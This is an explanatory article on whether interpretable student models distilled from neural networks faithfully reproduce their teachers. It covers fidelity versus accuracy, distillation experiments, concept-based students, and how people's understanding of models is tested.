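# Are interpretable student models that match their teacher's accuracy understood by people?

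## What is an interpretable student model?

An interpretable student model is a machine-learning model in a readable form, such as a decision tree or a list of rules, trained to reproduce the outputs of a model people cannot read. The unreadable model is usually a neural network, whose outputs depend on thousands or even billions of numerical weights with no obvious individual meaning. Researchers have built such students for uses including medical records, loan scoring and retail banking, hoping to keep most of the network's accuracy in a model that a doctor or loan officer could follow.

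In a typical case from the 1990s, a neural network used a set of market indicators to predict whether the exchange rate between the US dollar and the German mark would rise or fall the next day. Mark Craven and Jude Shavlik, computer scientists at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, used their program TREPAN to extract a small decision tree from the network. In *Using Neural Networks for Data Mining*, Craven and Shavlik (1997) reported that the network was right on 61.6 per cent of test days and the tree on 60.6 per cent. The tree had five decision points, which used input features 14 times in total. C4.5, a standard program, grew a tree directly from the historical data that was right on 54.6 per cent of test days and used features 53 times.

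*Understanding Time-Series Networks*, an article on the same experiment, claims in its abstract that the extracted tree "equals the network in terms of predictive accuracy" and gives a "comprehensible" representation of what the network had learned. The tree and the network differed by one percentage point, or about two days in a test period of 216, so "equals" is fair enough. The claim that the tree is comprehensible is harder to check. The evidence for it was the tree's length, measured by counting feature mentions, which Craven and Shavlik contended is a good indicator of how comprehensible a tree is. This count doesn't show whether a person who studied the tree would understand it, or would then understand the network.

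### Teachers, students and distillation

A student is a model trained to reproduce the behaviour of another trained network, called the teacher. Distillation means training the student on the teacher's outputs instead of, or together with, the true labels. Engineers first train the teacher on labelled examples. They then run it on a set of inputs, record its outputs, and adjust the student to match them as closely as possible. These inputs do not need true labels, because the teacher's outputs serve as the targets.

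A classifier's recorded outputs are usually probabilities, which carry more information than a label alone. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) gives the example of a photograph of a BMW, which a network may assign only a tiny probability of being a garbage truck, but one still many times larger than the probability of being a carrot. Ratios like this reflect how the teacher generalises.

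In one line, the quantity that training minimises is

L = α · H(p_T, p_S) + (1 − α) · H(y, p_S)

where p_T stands for the teacher's probabilities on an input, p_S for the student's, y for the true label, and H for cross-entropy, a measure of mismatch between two probability distributions. The number α, between 0 and 1, sets the mix. At α = 1 the true labels play no part. Hinton and colleagues generally got their best results with much less weight on the true labels than on the teacher's outputs, though in a speech-recognition experiment they gave the labels a relative weight of 0.5. When the student outputs plain numbers, the squared difference between teacher and student can take the place of cross-entropy.

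If a teacher puts nearly all the probability on one class, its outputs look like ordinary labels. *Using Knowledge Distillation to improve interpretable models in a retail banking context* (2022) points out that this removes the reason for distilling. Hinton's remedy is a "temperature" T. A network computes a raw score zᵢ for each class i, and the formula exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T) turns these scores into probabilities that become more even as T rises. The student trains at the same high temperature used for the teacher's outputs, then runs at T = 1.

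This loss does not measure whether a person can understand the student, so any readability comes from the form that engineers chose before training. A decision tree passes each input through a series of tests, such as whether blood pressure exceeds 150, until it reaches a leaf that holds the prediction. An additive model computes a separate contribution from each input feature and sums them, so the whole model can be shown as one curve per feature. Other students are sets of if-then rules or short programs in ordinary code.

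Two further kinds of student depend on what happens inside a network. Each layer of a network converts its input into a list of numbers, called activations. If a network names bird species from photographs and its last hidden layer has 512 units, that layer turns each photograph into a point with 512 coordinates. The space of these points is called a latent space. Photographs that the network treats as similar lie close together in it. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) describes explaining a prediction by showing the training examples nearest to the input in this space.

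The coordinates come without names. A concept is a property with a human name or description, such as "red beak", that researchers take some internal variable to stand for. It need not match a single unit. Liu, Wang and Matwin (2018), in *Improving the Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks with Knowledge Distillation*, cite research which found that in the higher layers the meaning lies in the space as a whole and not in individual units. (Craven and Shavlik use "concept" in an older sense, for the entire function that a network has learned.)

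A concept bottleneck model first predicts a list of named concepts from a photograph (red beak, yes; webbed feet, no) and then predicts the species from that list alone, so a person can read the list and correct an entry by hand. A sparse network is a neural network trained so that most of its weights or internal variables are zero, which leaves fewer parts to inspect.

### From small models to readable ones

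As early as 1996, Craven and Shavlik's *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* aimed to produce a description that people can comprehend and that classifies cases in the same way as a given network. Their algorithm, TREPAN, treats the network as a black box that it can query. It labels the training data with the network's predictions and then grows a decision tree from them. Ordinary tree-growing programs have few examples left near the bottom of a tree. TREPAN avoids this by generating artificial inputs that satisfy all the conditions on the path to a node and having the network classify them, so that every split is based on at least 1,000 cases. It always expands the node with the largest potential gain in agreement with the network, and it stops at a size limit, which was 15 internal nodes in these experiments.

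The networks reached 84.5 per cent accuracy on a set of heart-disease records, the TREPAN trees 81.8 per cent and the C4.5 trees 71.0 per cent. Craven and Shavlik called comprehensibility "problematic to measure" and counted parts of the tree instead. Which trees scored as simpler depended on the parts they counted. The TREPAN trees for heart disease had fewer internal nodes than the C4.5 trees (11.8 against 17.5 on average) but more symbols (20.8 against 17.5), because a single TREPAN node can hold a compound test such as "at least two of these three conditions". A score like this, which researchers compute without involving any people, is a proxy measure.

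The next wave of work aimed instead to make models smaller and faster. In *Model compression*, Buciluǎ, Caruana and Niculescu-Mizil (2006) wanted models that could run on devices with little computing power, such as hearing aids. Their teachers were ensembles, large collections of models whose predictions are combined, and their students were single neural networks. Ba and Caruana report in *Do Deep Nets Really Need to be Deep?* that a student with a thousandth of the parameters was often as accurate as the ensemble. They also trained networks with a single hidden layer to mimic deep ones on a speech task. One of these students made errors on 21.6 per cent of speech sounds, against 23.1 per cent for a network of similar size that they trained on the true labels. The student had 8,000 hidden units and about 12 million parameters, so nobody could read it, but their purpose did not require that.

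Hinton and colleagues named the method "distillation". They too wanted models that need less computation to deploy. On a standard set of handwritten digits, their large network made 67 test errors. A smaller one made 146 when they trained it on labels alone and 74 when they added the large network's outputs as targets. They then removed every 3 from the student's training data. After they adjusted one parameter, the student misclassified only 14 of the 1,010 threes in the test set, so it had learned a good deal about what a 3 looks like from the teacher's outputs on other digits.

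Hinton and colleagues also suggested treating the knowledge that passes from teacher to student as a mapping from inputs to outputs. People tend to identify a network's knowledge with its weights, which makes it hard to see how the same knowledge could take another form. If knowledge is the mapping, an engineer can replace a network with a tree and lose nothing, as long as the mapping stays the same. But this view leaves out how either model gets from the input to the output, which is often what a person asking for an explanation wants to know.

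By 2018 researchers were again distilling models into readable students. In *Learning Global Additive Explanations for Neural Nets Using Model Distillation*, Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2018) write that they use distillation "for a different purpose" from the original one, to explain the teacher. Liu and colleagues also aimed at interpretation when they distilled image-recognition networks into decision trees, but their main result was that the distilled trees were about 1 to 5 per cent more accurate than ordinary trees of the same depth. They took the students to be readable because they were decision trees.

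### What "interpretable" can mean

Lipton questioned whether a model is interpretable just because it is a tree. He found that papers used "interpretable" for several different properties, often without defining it, and he distinguished four. Three are kinds of transparency, which concerns how a model works.

Simulatability applies to the model as a whole. A person should be able to take the input and the model's parameters and work through every calculation to the prediction in reasonable time. For trees, this can refer to the total size of the tree or to the work needed for one case. A balanced tree with 1,024 leaves needs only ten tests to classify any one patient, but it contains 1,023 tests in all, too many for anyone to take in at once. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) makes a similar point about rules. Each may be simple, but there may be too many for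 a reader to understand. Lipton concludes that deep trees and unwieldy rule lists can be less transparent than a compact neural network. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still uses the idea, limiting the depth of its decision trees to keep them simulatable. In experiments with people, simulatability is defined more narrowly as how well someone who has seen a model or its explanation can predict its outputs on new cases.

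Decomposability requires every input, parameter and calculation to have an intuitive explanation, which rules out even short models if their inputs are anonymous or heavily processed. Lipton warns that an intuitive part can still mislead. For example, the weight on vaccination in a linear model of flu risk may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and immune deficiency.

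Lipton defines algorithmic transparency as a property of the training procedure. Training a linear model provably converges to a unique solution, but no such guarantee was available for deep networks when he wrote. Later surveys redefined the term as understanding the steps from input to output, and *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) holds that every simulatable model is also decomposable and algorithmically transparent. Under Lipton's definition, that would not follow for a distilled tree, because a person might easily work through the tree by hand even though its training targets came from a network whose own training remains poorly understood.

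The remaining property is post-hoc explanation, which provides useful information about a trained model without necessarily revealing its mechanism. Lipton's examples include verbal justifications, pictures of the image regions that most affect an output, and simple linear models fitted to a complex model's behaviour around one case. He cautions that such explanations can be plausible but wrong.

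### Replacing the teacher or explaining it

A student model can be transparent itself and also serve as a post-hoc explanation of its teacher. These two uses have different standards for success.

Suppose a bank distils a network into a tree and then uses the tree instead of the network. Staff need to understand only the tree, and disagreements between the two models do no harm unless the tree's decisions are worse. But if the bank keeps using the network and offers the tree as an explanation of the network's decisions, that explanation is false for every customer on whom the models disagree, even when the tree is right and the network is wrong.

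Tan and colleagues tested their students against the explanatory standard. They trained networks on pneumonia records in which measurements such as respiration rate had been grouped into a few bins, then fitted additive students to the networks' outputs using the original, continuous measurements. The students' curves still showed the expected intervals. This is good evidence that the curves captured something real about the teacher, although the researchers had planted this feature and knew to look for it. Work on extraction often pursues both uses together. Craven and Shavlik wanted trees that classify as the network does and outperform those C4.5 could grow from the data.

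A student model that matches its teacher's accuracy must meet four further conditions to be understood. First, if it is meant to explain the teacher, it has to carry out the same computation. Two models that are right equally often may be right about different cases (the share of cases on which they agree is called fidelity), and even two models that always agree may compute their outputs differently. Second, the student has to be small enough to read while still being accurate enough to match a network. Third, if it uses named concepts, they have to match their names. A variable labelled "red beak" may also carry information about the species that has nothing to do with beaks, a fault known as leakage. Fourth, people have to succeed when tested on the model, for instance by predicting its output on a new case or finding its mistakes.

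## Does a student with the teacher's accuracy compute what the teacher computes?

Two models can match in accuracy, in fidelity (the share of cases where they agree) or in mechanism. They share a mechanism if they use the same information and combine it the same way.

Suppose a teacher and a student each sort 1,000 loan applications into "will repay" and "will default", and each classifies 900 correctly. How often they agree depends on how many of their errors are on the same applications.

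| Where the errors fall | Both right | Both wrong | Disagree | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the same 100 cases | 900 | 100 | 0 | 100% |
| Independently | 810 | 10 | 180 | 82% |
| Never on the same case | 800 | 0 | 200 | 80% |

If the errors are independent, the student gets wrong a tenth of the 100 cases that the teacher gets wrong, so they share 10 errors. For any two-class task,

fidelity = 1 − e_T − e_S + 2b

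where e_T and e_S are the error rates of the teacher and the student, and b is the share of cases that both get wrong. With more than two classes agreement can be lower, because two models that err on the same case may give different wrong answers.

A high fidelity score can also mean very little, because two models that are each 99 per cent accurate must agree on at least 98 per cent of cases, even if nobody trained one to imitate the other.

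A student can match many of its teacher's predictions but compute them differently. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, gives an example from criminal justice. Most models that predict whether a released prisoner will be arrested again use age and criminal history, and don't explicitly use race. But age and criminal history are correlated with race in the available data, so a second model could reproduce many of the predictions with a rule about race. That rule would be a false explanation of how the first model made them.

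Rudin suspects that something like this happened with COMPAS, a proprietary risk score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that race helped to predict them, and alleged that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin thinks COMPAS may well not depend on race, except through race's correlation with age and criminal history. But a model fitted to COMPAS scores cannot settle which inputs the formula uses, so COMPAS could still depend on race.

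### Accurate students that disagree with their teachers

Students often disagree considerably with their teachers. Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) measured this disagreement in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* under conditions that should have favoured close copying. They gave the student the same architecture as the teacher, so it had the capacity to match the teacher perfectly, and trained it on the teacher's outputs without true labels.

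On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the teacher was 74.8 per cent accurate and the student 75.3 per cent, but they gave the same answer on only 85.5 per cent of test images. On film reviews to be classified as positive or negative, the teacher was 79.4 per cent accurate and the student 80.4 per cent, and they agreed on 86.5 per cent.

By the formula above, independent errors would have produced about 68 per cent agreement on the film reviews, and the two accuracies allow at most 99 per cent. The actual agreement was above 68 per cent, so the student had picked up something from its teacher, or at least found the same reviews difficult. But it still disagreed with its teacher on more than one review in eight. It was right in slightly over half of those disagreements, so its departures from the teacher's predictions made it more accurate than the teacher.

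Some reviews or photographs are hard for every model, so two models tend to agree more often than they would if their errors were independent. For a stricter baseline, Stanton and colleagues trained other students by the same procedure on a different teacher and measured how often these students agreed with the original teacher. In experiments on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, this agreement was often nearly as high as for students trained on the original teacher's outputs. Much of the apparent imitation in these experiments may simply be competent models getting the same easy photographs right.

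A student can copy its teacher closely on an easy task. For handwritten digits, the researchers trained a small teacher network on only 200 examples, so it was only 84 to 86 per cent accurate. A fully trained teacher would have been right over 99 per cent of the time, which would have made high agreement almost automatic. With enough extra training images, an identical student agreed with this weaker teacher on over 99 per cent of test digits.

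On CIFAR-100, a larger network agreed with a teacher of the same architecture on fewer than 80 per cent of test images, even after the researchers added 50,000 synthetic images to the training data. Without the extra images, the student was more accurate than its teacher. Adding them raised its fidelity to the teacher, which brought its accuracy down towards the teacher's.

### Why the copying fails

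Limited capacity, meaning a limit on the functions a model can represent, may explain why small students disagree with their teachers, but it can't explain why students disagree with teachers that have the same architecture. *On the Efficacy of Knowledge Distillation* (2019) found that small students disagreed most with the largest teachers, and concluded that they lacked the capacity to mimic them. But when Stanton and colleagues doubled the depth of a student, agreement rose by only 2 to 3 percentage points. A different family of image networks gave similar results, so the choice of architecture did not cause the disagreement.

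Another possible explanation is that many students could match the teacher on the training data and still differ from it elsewhere. The researchers tried distilling on distorted, blended and synthetic images, and the best of these methods reached 86 per cent agreement with a teacher made of five networks. Raising the temperature alone, which evens out the teacher's probabilities, had already given 84.5 per cent. Distilling on real images that the teacher had never trained on improved agreement slightly, to around 85 per cent at best. Random noise and unrelated photographs reduced it.

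The main cause was optimisation, as students often failed to match the teacher even on the images used for distillation. In a simplified experiment with a smaller network, agreement on those images rose only from 79 per cent after 300 passes through the data to 83.3 per cent after 5,000. The researchers then started the student from a mixture of random weights and the teacher's final weights. When the teacher's weights made up a quarter or less of the mixture, training reached a different solution that disagreed substantially with the teacher. At 37.5 per cent, agreement rose to nearly 100 per cent. The student was therefore capable of reproducing the teacher, but ordinary training did not find the weights that would do so.

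*Student Capacity Moderates Knowledge Distillation Effectiveness* (2026) compares four teacher-student pairs of image networks. It reports that distillation significantly improved accuracy for only one of two student sizes, and only when the student trained on the teacher's internal features. Agreement with the teacher was about the same in all four pairs, so here too the gains in accuracy did not come from closer imitation.

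All these students were neural networks, so the results do not transfer directly to trees or rule lists, which engineers usually fit by other methods. Still, it would be surprising if readable students matched their teachers more easily, because their capacity is limited and a decision tree cannot be initialized from the teacher's weights.

### How closely readable students agree with their teachers

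*ConceptDistil* (Bento, Moreira and colleagues, 2022) describes concept-based students for detecting fraud in online shopping. The student is trained on labels derived from fraud analysts' judgements to predict which concepts apply to a transaction. It then computes a fraud score as a weighted sum of those predictions. Fidelity was 91.43 per cent for a teacher made of many small decision trees and 97.10 per cent for a neural-network teacher. Plain distillation, without concept prediction, reached 93.31 and 98.44 per cent.

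Adding concepts therefore reduced fidelity by fairly small amounts, 1.9 and 1.3 percentage points. Bento and colleagues define fidelity as 1 minus the average absolute difference between the teacher's and student's scores, which run from 0 to 1, not as the share of cases on which the two models agree. A fidelity of 97.10 per cent means the scores differ by 0.029 on average. That could be a gap of 0.029 on every transaction, or 0.29 on a tenth of them and none on the rest. If the shop blocks every transaction that scores above 0.5, even a tiny gap changes the decision when the teacher's score is 0.49 and the student's is 0.51.

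The student is also harder to interpret than a weighted sum with fixed weights, because a separate neural network computes new weights for each transaction from the full transaction data, not just the concepts. An analyst can see how much each concept contributed to a score, but not how the network computed the weights.

Moreira, Bono and colleagues (2024) used the same fidelity measure in *DiConStruct* for students that connect concepts in a causal graph, with arrows running from causes to effects and ending at the teacher's score. The tasks included recognising warblers in bird photographs and detecting fraud. When the arrows had fixed strengths, fidelity was 94.3 per cent on birds and 96.6 per cent on fraud, compared with 96.3 and 97.9 per cent for plain distillation.

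These figures also need a baseline. About 12.6 per cent of the bird photographs show warblers. If the teacher's scores average about the same, a student that outputs zero for every photograph would have a fidelity of 87.4 per cent. The measure's useful range on this task would then be roughly 87 to 100 per cent, and 94.3 per cent is a little over halfway up that range.

A second version of the student scored 98.8 per cent on birds and 99.3 per cent on fraud, higher than plain distillation. It recalculates the strengths of the arrows for each case, using the teacher's score as one of the inputs. Moreira and colleagues acknowledge that this accounts for the high fidelity. A student that is given the teacher's score can reproduce it without modelling how the teacher computed it.

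In *SurroCBM*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2023) built a system that learns concepts from images without human concept labels and passes them to small decision trees. They tested it on pictures of three-digit numbers whose digits were 0, 1 or 5, with four teachers that each predicted the answer to a different question about the number.

| Teacher's task | Concepts used | Tree nodes | Match | Match after extra training |
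|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name the first digit | 1 | 2 | 93.6% | 96.0% |
| Odd or even | 1 | 2 | 93.9% | 95.3% |
| Are the last two digits equal? | 2 | 8 | 88.2% | 94.5% |
| Sum of the three digits | 3 | 27 | 51.6% | 73.2% |

The system generated the images for the extra training, and the teacher labeled them. Pan and colleagues call the score "accuracy" but treat it as a measure of how well the student mimics the teacher. They attribute the poor result for sums to the task having ten possible answers. The task also requires the most combining of concepts, and even with the largest tree the student missed more than a quarter of the cases. Good results at naming one digit are little evidence that the method could capture a more involved computation.

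Whether a student matches its teacher can depend on the metric. In *Model Distillation for Faithful Explanations of Medical Code Predictions*, Wood-Doughty, Cachola and Dredze (2022) distilled networks that assign diagnosis and procedure codes to hospital discharge notes. Each student was a set of linear models, one per code, that added up weights for the words in a note. One student came close to its teacher on AUC (0.901 against 0.906), which measures how well a model ranks notes that have a code above notes that don't. But its F1, which scores the final yes-or-no decisions, was only 0.142, against the teacher's 0.224. Both metrics are averaged over all the codes.

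They also compared each student with an ordinary linear classifier trained on the true codes without access to the teachers' outputs. For one of the three teachers, this classifier's decisions matched the teacher's better than the student's did, with an overall F1 of 0.511 against 0.454. The student had a slightly higher AUC, and a different decision cut-off might have raised its F1. Even so, the result shows in a readable model what Stanton and colleagues saw in networks, that a model can agree with a teacher without having learned anything from it.

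### Agreement that breaks down on new kinds of data

A student that agrees with its teacher on familiar data may disagree with it on other data. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, using proxies made by simplifying part of a network and leaving the rest intact. This method should make a faithful copy easier to get than training a separate student from scratch.

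The networks were transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer contains attention heads, which determine how much information each position in a sequence takes from earlier positions. For every position, a head computes two lists of numbers, a query and a key. It compares the current position's query with the earlier keys and takes the most information from the positions whose keys match best.

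The researchers first trained a two-layer transformer on 200,000 strings of balanced brackets, with 20 types of bracket nested up to ten deep. To predict a closing bracket correctly, a model has to find the most recent opening bracket that is still unclosed. They then collected the keys and queries that the second layer produced on 1,000 training strings, and simplified them in two ways:

- Singular value decomposition finds the directions along which the keys and queries vary most. The proxy keeps the first few directions and discards the rest.
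- Clustering sorts the keys and queries into groups. The proxy replaces each one with the centre of its nearest group.

Another proxy, which needed no data, directed all of the head's attention to the best-matching position instead of spreading it over several, as the original head does. For each proxy, the researchers ran the altered network and checked whether its final prediction matched the original network's.

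With four of the 32 dimensions left, the proxy matched nearly 100 per cent of the original's predictions on new strings whose pattern of opening and closing brackets had occurred in training. On unfamiliar patterns, the original was still almost perfectly accurate, but the proxy's predictions differed considerably from the original's. On strings with deeper nesting than in training, the original was about 75 per cent accurate. At depths 11 and 12, a proxy with eight dimensions failed on some cases that the original got right.

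The single-position proxy matched the original on everything except deeper nesting, where it was slightly more accurate. Someone using it to predict the original's behaviour would therefore have been too optimistic, whereas some of the other proxies would have made them too pessimistic.

Plots of the reduced keys and queries had suggested that the network computed the nesting depth at each position and then searched for the most recent unclosed bracket at that depth, much like an algorithm people had written for the task. Friedman and colleagues found that the simplified versions kept coarse features, such as whether the depth was odd or even, but lost finer detail that the network relied on for unfamiliar strings. The simplification keeps whatever varies most in the sample used to build it, so it may lose a feature that varies little there but matters a great deal on other data. Building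 the simplified version from a wider sample might narrow the gap in some cases.

They repeated the test on transformers trained on Java to predict the next character of code. They simplified one attention head at a time and counted how often the prediction stayed the same, among characters that the original got right. Agreement was consistently lower on other programming languages than on Java. The drop was largest when they simplified a head that seems to help the network copy words from earlier in the code. With that head simplified, agreement on repeated words was 75 per cent for Java and as low as 61 per cent for other languages. Agreement did not clearly drop on Java code with deeper nesting, so new data does not always cause a problem.

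The networks were small, and the researchers simplified only one component at a time. They suspect that simplifying several at once would widen the gaps, which matters for the interpretable replacements others have since built for parts of large language models.

### Using the student instead of the teacher

Rudin argues that people should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining opaque ones, because explanations differ from the models they describe. An explanation with perfect fidelity would make the original model unnecessary. One that agrees with the model 90 per cent of the time is wrong for a tenth of the people affected, and nobody can be sure which people those are.

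When the student replaces the teacher, as when the bank swaps its network for a tree, disagreeing with the teacher is not necessarily a defect. In the loan example with independent errors, the models disagree on 180 applications, and because they are equally accurate, each is right about 90 of them. A lender that switches to the student therefore makes as many correct decisions as before. The errors affect different applicants, but there is no reason to prefer the teacher's errors. The lender also gains a model whose explanations accurately describe how it reaches its decisions.

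Rudin adds that this often loses no accuracy. A three-rule model that uses only age and number of past crimes predicts re-arrest as accurately as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 pieces of information. If clerks mistype 1 per cent of these, over half of all COMPAS forms will contain an error. COMPAS also leaves out the seriousness of the current crime. A judge may not know this, but could see such an omission at once in a transparent model. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, changing the algorithm on a fixed dataset changed performance by at most 1 per cent. Interpretable results helped the team find faults in the data, and correcting these improved performance significantly.

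Rudin therefore proposes that nobody should use an opaque model for a decision that deeply affects lives without proving that no interpretable model has similar accuracy (as summarised in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, 2021).

The case is strongest for tables of data with meaningful columns, as Rudin says, but even there it can fail for one kind of readable model. Moreira and colleagues trained concept bottleneck models directly on fraud data. At a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, these models caught 47.5 per cent of fraud, while the opaque network caught 63.4 per cent. Some other interpretable model might have done better, and many of the concept labels were machine-made estimates. But a company facing this gap has an obvious motive to keep the network and use the student only as an explanation.

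Rudin's defence of replacement then no longer applies. If the student ignores an applicant's postcode, for example, that is not evidence that the network does too, unless someone has separately shown that the two work alike. Wood-Doughty and colleagues reply that no explanation of this sort is perfect, so it is sensible to measure agreement between the models and to check, before explaining an important prediction, that both make it. This is an improvement because it catches cases where the student's answer differs from the teacher's, but it misses a student that gives the same answer for another reason, as in Rudin's example about race.

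If the student replaces the teacher, people still have to understand the student. Rudin writes that interpretable models provide their own explanations, which are faithful to what the models compute. A model with 10,000 rules is as faithful in this sense as a model with three, and a neural network's weights also describe exactly what the network computes. Rudin recognises that faithfulness is not enough, and recommends sparse models for many kinds of data because people can handle only about seven items at once.

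That general fact about memory doesn't test whether anyone understands a given student model. Wood-Doughty and colleagues had no clinician to judge whether the passages their student models selected were informative, so they used a classifier trained to imitate one clinician's earlier ratings. The classifier matched those ratings 67.2 per cent of the time.

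## How is a person's understanding of a model tested?

Wood-Doughty and colleagues used a classifier in place of a clinician, which is one of many substitutes for testing a model on people. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) proposed sorting tests of interpretability by how far they are from real use. They defined interpretability as the ability to explain or present something in terms a human can understand. On that definition, the evidence that a tree or a rule list is interpretable has to come from people eventually. They complained that researchers mostly relied on a feeling that "you'll know it when you see it", declaring a class of models interpretable, such as sparse linear models, and then presenting an algorithm that finds better models within that class.

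### Three levels of evaluation

In application-grounded evaluation, the intended users do the real task with the model. If the model is meant to help a hospital with diagnosis, the hospital's doctors use it to diagnose patients, and researchers check whether the doctors diagnose better or catch more errors. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend comparing the result with how well people do when another person explains the case to them. They also accept a shorter or partial version of the task, because experts' time is expensive.

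Human-grounded evaluation tests people on a simplified task. For example, a researcher can recruit members of the public for an abstract task to test which explanations people understand under severe time pressure. This costs less and allows more participants and tighter control, but the results may not apply in a hospital.

Functionally-grounded evaluation uses a proxy measure, such as the depth of a tree or the number of features it uses, instead of testing people. Craven and Shavlik, for example, counted nodes and symbols. Doshi-Velez and Kim think proxies are most appropriate once experiments with people have validated the model class or the measure. They also accept proxies when a method is still immature or when experiments on people would be unethical.

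A measure validated for one purpose may be wrong for another. Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest that people's needs depend on their expertise and how much time they have. A doctor at a bedside has to absorb an explanation quickly, while a scientist studying a large dataset can spend hours on it. Someone checking a lender for discrimination needs to know the model's general pattern, while a rejected applicant needs the reasons for one decision. Doshi-Velez and Kim offer these ideas as hypotheses, and their paper lists how to choose proxies for particular applications as an open problem.

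### What the main tests ask people to do

In forward simulation, a participant sees a new input and predicts the model's output. A prediction is correct if it matches that output, even when the model is wrong. The score is the share of correct predictions, which is the same measure as fidelity, with a person in place of the student model.

Counterfactual simulation tests whether participants understand how changes to an input affect a model's output. Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed asking participants what they would have to change to get a different output. Testers can also change the input and ask participants to predict the new output. For example, they might tell a participant that the model rejected a loan application, then ask what it would decide on the same application with half the debt.

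Asking a person how a model's prediction would change if an input changed can expose a false account of the model that forward simulation would miss. In Rudin's example, a rule about race reproduces many predictions of a model that uses only age and criminal history. Someone who had learned that rule could do well at forward simulation. But if the tester changed only a prisoner's race, the person would often expect the prediction to change, and it would not.

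Doshi-Velez and Kim also mention error identification as a measure for real tasks. Participants see a model's outputs and pick out the wrong ones, which is close to what many users need to do. But an expert may spot a wrong diagnosis just by knowing the right one, so a fair test compares people who have the explanation with people who don't. It also counts false alarms, because a participant who flags every output will catch every error.

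The odd-one-out test, also known as an intrusion test, comes from research on topic models, which group words that tend to occur together. Given the list "goal, striker, penalty, mortgage, league", most people would pick out "mortgage" as the word a tester had added. Doshi-Velez and Kim count this as a form of forward simulation, because the participant has to tell the model's real output from a corrupted one. Success shows that the group makes sense to people, but they may still not know how the model uses it or be able to predict a decision that depends on it.

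Joint decision tests measure how well a person and a model do together. These tests resemble real use, but people can score well on them without understanding the model. Suppose a loan officer working alone is right on 70 per cent of applications and the model is right on 85 per cent. An officer who accepts every recommendation would reach 85 per cent without reading any explanations. A more informative test measures separately how often officers accept the model's correct recommendations and how often they override its wrong ones.

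Researchers can also ask people to rate how clear or satisfying an explanation is, or to choose the better of two. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, distinguishes an explanation's plausibility (whether it seems coherent and understandable to people), its utility (whether it helps them achieve a goal) and its faithfulness (whether it reflects what the model computed). A rating mostly measures plausibility, and as Lipton cautioned, a plausible explanation can be wrong. Sun adds that a plausible but wrong explanation may give people unjustified confidence in the model.

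### Measuring what an explanation adds

A participant who predicts 80 per cent of a model's outputs after reading an explanation may have been able to predict 80 per cent without it. Experimenters therefore measure the simulatability gain:

gain = success with the explanation − success without it

Success is the share of test cases where the participant correctly predicts the model's output. For a decision tree, people "without the explanation" would see examples of the tree's inputs and outputs but not the tree itself.

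The choice of test cases matters as well. If a model is right 90 per cent of the time, a participant who ignores it and answers every question correctly will match 90 per cent of its outputs. More generally, on a task with two possible answers, let a be the share of test cases that the model gets right and q the share that the participant would get right by just solving the task. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so if their errors are independent,

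expected score = a·q + (1 − a)·(1 − q)

When the model gets half the test cases wrong, a is 0.5 and the expected score is 50 per cent, whatever q is. To do better, a participant has to know something about the model's errors or happen to share them.

In the loan example with independent errors, the student agrees with the teacher on 90 per cent of the cases the teacher gets right and 10 per cent of those it gets wrong. On a test of predicting the teacher's answers that has equal numbers of both, a person who understands the student perfectly and always gives its answer would score 50 per cent. So a student can match its teacher's accuracy and still be useless for predicting where the teacher goes wrong.

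Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, ran simulation tests with these controls on two networks. One classified excerpts from film reviews as positive or negative, with about 81 per cent accuracy. The other predicted from census records whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, with about 83 per cent accuracy. The participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics, and they gave 2,166 responses.

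In the forward test, participants first studied 16 examples with the true labels and the model's predictions. They then predicted the model's outputs on 16 or 32 new cases, without looking back at the examples. Next they studied the same 16 examples with explanations, and then predicted the outputs on the same new cases again. Only the study examples had explanations, because an explanation of a test case would often reveal the model's output. In the counterfactual test, participants saw an input, its true label, the model's prediction and an altered version of the input, and predicted the model's output for the altered version. They did this once without an explanation of the original prediction and once with one.

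Hase and Bansal balanced the forward test so that correct and incorrect predictions of each class were equally common, so always giving the same answer scored 50 per cent. In the counterfactual test, the model's prediction had an even chance of staying the same after the input was altered. Participants were told about the balancing and took a screening test to check that they understood it.

They compared five kinds of explanation:

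- LIME fits a small linear model to the network's outputs around one case, so it is in effect a readable student that covers only that neighbourhood.
- Anchor finds a rule that, wherever it applies, makes the same output very likely.
- The prototype method is itself a network. It classifies a case by the stored example it most resembles, and it was nearly as accurate as the ordinary networks.
- The decision-boundary method edits the input step by step until the output changes.
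- The composite method combines the other four.

The table gives the gains in percentage points. The first two columns of figures split the responses by dataset, and the last two split the same responses by type of test.

| Explanation | Film reviews | Census records | Forward | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 1.0 | **11.3** | 5.7 | 5.3 |
| Anchor | 1.7 | 5.0 | 0.9 | 5.7 |
| Prototype | 3.7 | 1.7 | −2.6 | **9.5** |
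| Decision boundary | −1.9 | 5.3 | −0.9 | 2.5 |
| Composite | 3.8 | 0.3 | −2.1 | 7.4 |

Only the two gains in bold were statistically significant at the 5 per cent level. Among 20 comparisons, about one would reach that level by chance even if no explanation helped, so the evidence for these two is fairly weak. The 95 per cent interval for LIME on census records runs from about 2 to 20 points, and most of the other intervals include both a useful benefit and some harm. The study found no clear sign that the other explanations worked, but with intervals this wide it doesn't show that they are useless.

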